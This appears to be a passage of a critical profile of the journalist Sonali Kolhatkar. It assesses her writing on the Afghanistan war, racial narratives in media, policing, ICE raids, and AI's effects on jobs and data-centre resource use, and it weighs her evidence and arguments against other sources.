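The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, and *YES!* published Kolhatkar's essay nine days later. In it she recalled RAWA's October 2001 warning that American attacks would give the Taliban "an excuse" and strengthen fundamentalists across the region. She argued that the United States had then empowered the warlords and finally negotiated with the Taliban, and that no amount of bombing would free Afghan women.

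Two of her figures are wrong or misleading. She wrote that the Taliban had gained a military worth $83 billion, but that was roughly what the United States had spent on Afghan forces over twenty years, including pay and training. The Pentagon later valued the equipment left behind at about $7 billion. Her figure of more than 70,000 Afghan civilians killed appears to come from Brown University's Costs of War project, which counted about 46,000 in Afghanistan and reached the higher number only by including Pakistan.

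The essay reportedly won a Los Angeles Press Club prize in 2022. Seven Stories Press says on its page for *Bleeding Afghanistan* that Kolhatkar won an award from the club for national political commentary. This is probably the same prize, but the publisher doesn't give the year or the title of the winning piece.

Her view of negotiations is unclear. In 2009 she and Rawi called a negotiated settlement the first step, but in 2021 she treated American talks with the Taliban as a betrayal. The two positions would be consistent if she objected to who took part, and in a column that summer she did complain that American diplomats had left out the Afghan government. But any settlement would have had to include the Taliban, and she did not explain how women's rights would have survived it.

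The book's account of how politicians used women's rights has held up well. In a conversation published by Human Rights Watch (2022), a speaker recalled that men who had shown little concern for Afghan women on 10 September 2001 soon "found feminist rhetoric helpful". The Afghan government's collapse within weeks also fits the book's description of a client state with shallow support. But the army was corrupt and had just lost American air support, so the collapse doesn't prove that the warlords were the main cause. Congress set up an Afghanistan War Commission to examine such questions, but the commission's report was still delayed in September 2026, according to MADRE's *Women Human Rights Defenders Demand Accountability* (2026).

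Smeal and Cho were also right, because the country did fall to the Taliban when the Americans left. The book's own remedy was never tested, because nobody sent a large peacekeeping force to the provinces in 2002 and the United States withdrew without first disarming the warlords.

The 2009 claim that life had improved for only a few women in Kabul has held up the worst. The Taliban banned girls from secondary school in 2021, women from university in 2022 and women from medical training in 2024. These bans did so much damage because many women and girls had gained access to education. By the foundation's figures, at least two million girls were in school in 2008. Some may rarely have attended, and Kolhatkar had told Piasecki in 2006 that hundreds of girls' schools had closed in a year. But even one million girls would be far more than a small elite in the capital. Kolhatkar's argument would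 be stronger if she accepted these gains and questioned whether they justified the deaths and whether they could ever have outlasted the troops who protected them.

The 2025 American aid cuts, as well as the Taliban, have contributed to the losses since then. Cone (2026), who examined the cuts' effect on Afghan women for Refugees International, reported that few maternity units remained in the province of Ghazni. This bears out Kolhatkar and Ingalls's 2006 fear that Afghans would lose basic services once American attention moved elsewhere.

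Afghan women who opposed the war have judged its end differently. RAWA told Kolhatkar in 2021 that the occupation had brought only "bloodshed, destruction and chaos". Fahima Gaheez, who runs a small charity that builds girls' schools, had never supported the war either but was furious at how it ended. In The Nation's *Afghan Women and Girls Are Caught in the Cross Fire*, she said the United States had delivered 38 million people to the Taliban "on a silver platter".

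## Later books and columns: narrative, race, economics and AI

*Bleeding Afghanistan* criticised the American press for what it left out. Kolhatkar's next book, *Rising Up: The Power of Narrative in Pursuing Racial Justice*, is about the stories that news organisations, Hollywood and social media repeat. City Lights, a San Francisco publisher, released it in June 2023. The short handbook draws on nearly two decades of her journalism about social movements.

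### How a narrative takes hold

Kolhatkar uses "narrative" to mean a recurring story through which a society explains who deserves what. The book opens in a Pasadena grocery store in 2011, where an angry white man accused her of "driving like an Asian" as she pushed her small child in a shopping cart. The insult made sense only because both already knew the stereotype that Asians drive badly. A narrative takes hold when people have heard a story so often that they apply it to strangers without checking it.

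In Kolhatkar's account, right-wing broadcasters, from the radio host Bob Grant to Tucker Carlson, openly promote such stories. She says establishment newspapers such as The New York Times have often left them unchallenged, for instance by not calling openly xenophobic politicians "racist". She thinks this is largely because white people dominate newsrooms. Social media lets people of colour bypass editors, as Darnella Frazier did in 2020 when she filmed a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd. But elites control the platforms, and Kolhatkar says the platforms' algorithms often favour racist stories.

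She devotes a chapter to police dramas, which she calls "copaganda". White writers dominate the writers' rooms for these series and tend to portray the police as white people experience them. She told Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, that the result is yet another show about "a cop who's a really nice person, doing the right thing". Producers cast Black actors as officers, which makes the police look innocent of racism. Viewers come to assume that police keep everyone safe, although people of colour suffer police brutality more often than white people.

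The last step is the hardest to prove, because people who already trust the police may choose to watch police dramas. Many white viewers have also had no bad experience with an officer that would make them doubt what they see. Television could be reinforcing trust they already had.

Kolhatkar's remedies include independent media, films by directors of colour, ethnic studies courses and private conversation. She recommends "calling in", a technique taught by the activist Loretta Ross for drawing someone into a discussion instead of denouncing them. She would ask a friend who loved *Green Book*, a film about a Black pianist and his white driver, what they liked most, then whether a Black director might have made a different film. She also recommends deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long doorstep conversations and exchange personal stories. Social scientists have studied whether deep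 canvassing changes people's minds, so the evidence for it is firmer than the evidence for her account of television. She values fiction too, and Red Hen Press plans to publish her first novel, *Queen of Aarohi*, in autumn 2027.

The book concludes that changing narratives without building a movement is merely public relations. One of its examples supports that warning. Kolhatkar credits independent media with leading the fight against the word "illegals" for undocumented immigrants, and in 2013 the Associated Press dropped "illegal immigrant" from its style guide. Campaigners had changed the vocabulary of many newsrooms, but that did not give them control of immigration policy, and in 2025 federal agents were raiding Los Angeles.

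Kirkus Reviews (2023), a trade magazine that reviews books before publication, found that Kolhatkar "argues persuasively" and called the book "a thoughtful prescription for social change". Its reviewer singled out her distinction between equality for Black Americans, which means removing official barriers to things like home ownership and education, and equity, which means paying reparations for slavery and segregation so that people can afford them. A reader could accept all her claims about the media and still reject reparations, because the case for them depends on what a society owes for past wrongs.

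Other reviewers were also friendly. In The Hindu, Shelley Walia placed the book in a "literature of affirmation" that gives a voice to people official history leaves out. *New Book by Sonali Kolhatkar*, a page of reviews on her own Rising Up With Sonali site, quotes Randy Shaw of the San Francisco site BeyondChron on her "keen understanding of the media environment". None of them challenged her on cause and effect. They might also have questioned a passage in which she compares an NPR interview with the sportswriter Howard Bryant to her own interview with him and judges hers more nuanced.

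### Two books of interviews

*Talking About Abolition: A Police-Free World Is Possible* (Seven Stories Press, 2025) argues against the belief that safety requires police. Kolhatkar makes the case through conversations with people who want to abolish policing, which lets them explain in detail what they would replace it with. The conversations are weaker evidence that the replacements would work, because a supporter's description of a police-free city cannot show what would happen to its crime rate.

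*Breaking ICE: Community Defense Against State Terror and MAGA Fascism* followed in 2026. Publishers Weekly dated it to August, but *Sonali Kolhatkar on Her New Book 'Breaking ICE'* (Mychalejko, 2026) gives September. ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Kolhatkar had been covering its raids since the start of Donald Trump's second term, including in street interviews in Los Angeles in June 2025. Early in 2026, her editor saw her interview with the Minnesota historian Yohuru Williams, asked whether she had more like it, and gave her six weeks to assemble a book.

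For *Breaking ICE*, Kolhatkar edited transcripts she already had, recorded a few new interviews to fill gaps and wrote a 4,000-word introduction. The publisher, Seven Stories Press, lists 19 interviewees on its page for the book. The first half is about tactics. Organisers describe handing out cards that explain people's legal rights, following and filming ICE agents, and warning the neighbourhood. Nikki Marín Baena, who co-founded an immigrant and labour rights group in North Carolina, has led protesters in song to calm things down during an operation. In the second half, historians and writers such as Robin D. G. Kelley and Viet Thanh Nguyen place the raids in a longer history. Kolhatkar traces the current campaign against immigrants to the months after the September 11 attacks, and she criticises presidents of both parties.

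Her main claim is that community defence works. "When you fight, you win," she told Eskow (2026) in the interview *Breaking ICE*, though she added that people would not succeed every time. As evidence, she cited Ron Gochez, a Los Angeles organiser in the book, who says ICE arrested less than 1% of the city's estimated undocumented population in two months of intense raids.

That figure doesn't show that the organisers kept arrests low. ICE might have arrested just as few people if nobody had followed its agents, because finding and detaining people takes time. At close to that rate, ICE would also arrest almost 6% of the undocumented population in a year, which few immigrants would regard as a victory. A comparison with a similar city that had no patrols would be better evidence, as would records of particular arrests that volunteers prevented. The book is more convincing as a manual, since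 organisers know from experience which tactics they could carry out.

Publishers Weekly called the collection "galvanizing" and "uplifting", according to an extract on the book's page on Kolhatkar's website. Most of the interviewers listed there are progressive broadcasters, though a Los Angeles Times newsletter also covered the book. Eskow's praise counts for less because Kolhatkar is a senior correspondent for his programme, *The Zero Hour*, and he introduced her as "my colleague and friend". Kolhatkar says *Breaking ICE* is getting far more attention than her earlier books, largely because of its timing.

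### From Truthdig to Economy for All

Kolhatkar wrote professionally well before these books. Her weekly column at Truthdig, a progressive news site, ran until 2020. Her best-known piece there, "We Need to Understand What Happened on Election Night, and Fast", explained Trump's 2016 victory through a conversation with her young child. According to Kolhatkar, the Los Angeles Press Club gave it first place for election commentary, and the judges praised its "sobering analysis".

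In July 2021, three months after her last daily broadcast, she joined *YES!* as racial justice editor. She later became a senior editor covering race, the economy and democracy. The magazine closed at the end of June 2025, a year later than the date on her website. YES! Media (2025) blamed slower donations and a drop in philanthropic funding for independent media. Truthout, a non-profit news site, took over the archive.

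Kolhatkar now writes monthly for Truthout and for OtherWords, a project of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank in Washington. She started her OtherWords column before *YES!* closed.

Her most regular outlet has been Economy for All, one of the Independent Media Institute's several journalism projects. She wrote a weekly column for it, according to her staff biography at *YES!*. The institute's page lists her as a writing fellow alongside the radio host Thom Hartmann and the journalist Alexander Zaitchik. The institute describes the project's purpose as making "the case for the general welfare", so the fellowship is openly for writers with a point of view.

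Other outlets republish the columns with a credit to the institute. AlterNet, for example, carried one about a city that technology billionaires planned to build in California. She argued that the idealistic talk around the project concealed a search for profit, quoting an investor's private note that predicted a "spectacular investment." Republishing brings her more readers than any single small site could. But a search for her views can turn up the same column many times, making her seem to have written more on a subject than she has.

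### The 2023 column on AI

Kolhatkar's main statement on artificial intelligence is her column *Replacing the Capitalist Dream of AI-Driven Profits*. The Canadian site Socialist Project published it in June 2023, so she wrote it then or shortly before. Janata Weekly, an Indian socialist magazine, and ZNetwork, an American left-wing site, ran almost identical texts.

Kolhatkar begins the column with deceptive images, propaganda and human extinction. She calls these "valid worries" but moves on to jobs, so she doesn't take a position on AI safety. She criticizes headlines like "Will AI replace your job?", which were common in 2023. She argues that this wording makes job losses sound as if no one controls them, when a small number of executives decide whether to replace people. She is applying her idea of narrative to economics, because a familiar story leads readers to fear a machine rather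 than its owners.

She then compares AI to a washing machine, another tool that saves labour, and says she would have no objection to it if workers got the free time without losing pay. The comparison leaves out who owns the machine. Someone who buys a washing machine keeps the hours it saves, but an employer who buys AI can keep the savings and dismiss the worker. This supports her point that ownership matters, though it also shows why employers won't share the gains just because the technology lets them.

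Kolhatkar called ChatGPT "basically a smarter Google", which fairly described the way many people used it in 2023 but is now outdated. By late 2026, AI systems could also carry out long tasks with little supervision, so they could take over much more of a job than a search engine could.

The lists she mocked as clickbait usually included graphic designers, copywriters, telemarketers and customer service agents. A speaker on the socialist podcast Confronting Capitalism called AI's effects on employment up to that point "very, very small" and saw them as an extension of what computers had been doing for 35 years. The speaker also said it was very early, so small effects then do not rule out large ones later.

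### Do employers have a choice?

Kolhatkar says replacing workers is "a choice being made in a system that relies on profit motives". How much choice a company has depends on its competitors. Suppose AI lets a call centre do the same work in half the hours. If the owner keeps everyone on full pay for a shorter week, the wage bill stays the same. A rival that dismisses half its staff can then offer clients a lower price, and a call centre with thin margins might soon lose its contracts. A company with little competition could share the gains with its workers for years.

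A socialist essay, Reform & Revolution's *AI Replacement Theory* (2026), rejects the idea of choice. It argues that under capitalism "AI will always be used to lay off workers" and to make those who remain work harder. "Always" is too strong, because a company can also use cheaper labour to expand. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, which also starts from Marx, cites Amazon, which displaced other retailers but became the second-largest employer. The paper considers very high unemployment from technology unlikely under capitalism, though workers still face a constant threat of losing their jobs to machines.

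Governments have more freedom than individual companies because a law applies to every competitor at once. The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI would probably have done limited damage in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were more progressive and antitrust policy was strong. Joseph Stiglitz, another Nobel laureate, told Fortune that AI could greatly worsen inequality. Both share Kolhatkar's concern about who gets the money. Krugman's comparison suggests that legislators, more than the executives she blames, decide how much harm AI does.

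### The evidence in the column

Kolhatkar calls AI "a giant windfall for corporations", citing a forecast that its market would grow from nearly $100 billion to nearly $2 trillion by 2030. But market size measures sales, not the sellers' profits or whatever their customers might save by replacing staff.

She also writes that the non-partisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that wealth inequality grew between 1979 and 2019. But the sentence she quotes from its report is about income inequality. Income is what a household receives in a year, and wealth is what it owns minus its debts. A surgeon with student loans, for example, may have a high income and no wealth. The report supports her claim that incomes at the top grew faster than the rest, but not her conclusion that the rich "hoarded more wealth".

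She is too quick to dismiss the CBO's other finding, that government transfers reduced income inequality more as they grew for the poorest fifth of households. She jokes that this only means "People benefitted when given benefits." But transfers could have grown and still done less to reduce inequality, for instance if more of the money had gone to better-off households. The finding is the best evidence in the column for her remedies, which include a renewed child tax credit, higher Social Security payments, reparations, a basic income and Medicare for All (a tax-funded health system).

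Of these, Medicare for All has the clearest connection to AI, because many Americans get health insurance through an employer and can lose it along with their job. Her proposals would make dismissal less frightening, but none would give workers a say in how their employer uses AI, which was the problem she began with. The column ends by calling for capitalism to be replaced, but her proposals would not do that either, since many capitalist countries already have tax-funded health care.

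Kolhatkar's weakest evidence comes from ChatGPT. She asked it whether a capitalist economic model "centers" human well-being, and it answered that capitalism "in its purest form" does not explicitly make this its primary objective. Most defenders of capitalism would agree. They usually argue that people pursuing their own interests make society richer without intending to, so capitalism should be judged by its results rather than its aims. She then used ChatGPT's word "belief" to argue that capitalism rests on faith, but a chatbot's choice of word is a poor guide to the evidence economists have.

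In her second question, Kolhatkar asked ChatGPT which system could "replace capitalism and ensure" prosperity for most people. It listed five, including socialism, and she concluded that "Even AI knows that there are alternatives". But she had assumed in her question that a replacement existed. A chatbot composes its answers from patterns in human writing, so the list shows that people have written about alternatives to capitalism, but not that any of them would work. Kolhatkar did print her exact questions, so readers can judge how much they shaped the answers.

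### Data centres

Kolhatkar returned to AI in a summer 2026 interview about the data centres it runs on. In her introduction, she said that Trump's AI plan of the previous year had directly incorporated recommendations from the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. She described data centres as "sucking up huge amounts of land and water", causing pollution and adding heat to a warming climate. In her first question, she acknowledged that some people like AI and even support data centres but do not want to live beside one. She then took the harm for granted, asking her guest why data centres were "so terrible for people, for the environment".

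The guest was Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group in the campaign against data centres. He said that in recent polls 70% to 80% of Americans did not want one in their community, up from between 30% and 50% six to eight months earlier. He said most of the water is used to generate electricity, because coal and gas plants boil water to drive turbines. Some developers, he added, also install gas or diesel generators on site, which pollute the air nearby. Kolhatkar agrees that data centres do harm, but that doesn't necessarily mean she supports all of the group's demands.

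Andy Masley, a writer who has spent much of the past two years checking such claims, reaches a very different conclusion. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Bateman and Masley (2026) discussed why large totals mislead people. Masley agrees with Meyer that most of the water goes to power generation, but he compares AI with other activities because nearly everything people buy or plug in uses water in the same way. He estimates that it would take 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts to raise an average person's water use or carbon emissions by 1%, and that making one pair of jeans uses as much water as about a million prompts.

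Masley's figures are a good answer to someone who feels guilty about using ChatGPT. They are less useful to a family living next to a row of diesel generators, who have to live with the noise and fumes of a data centre whose benefits are spread across the country. Kolhatkar's phrase "huge amounts" needed a comparison like Masley's, and residents deciding whether to oppose a particular site would also need figures for their own water supply and power grid.
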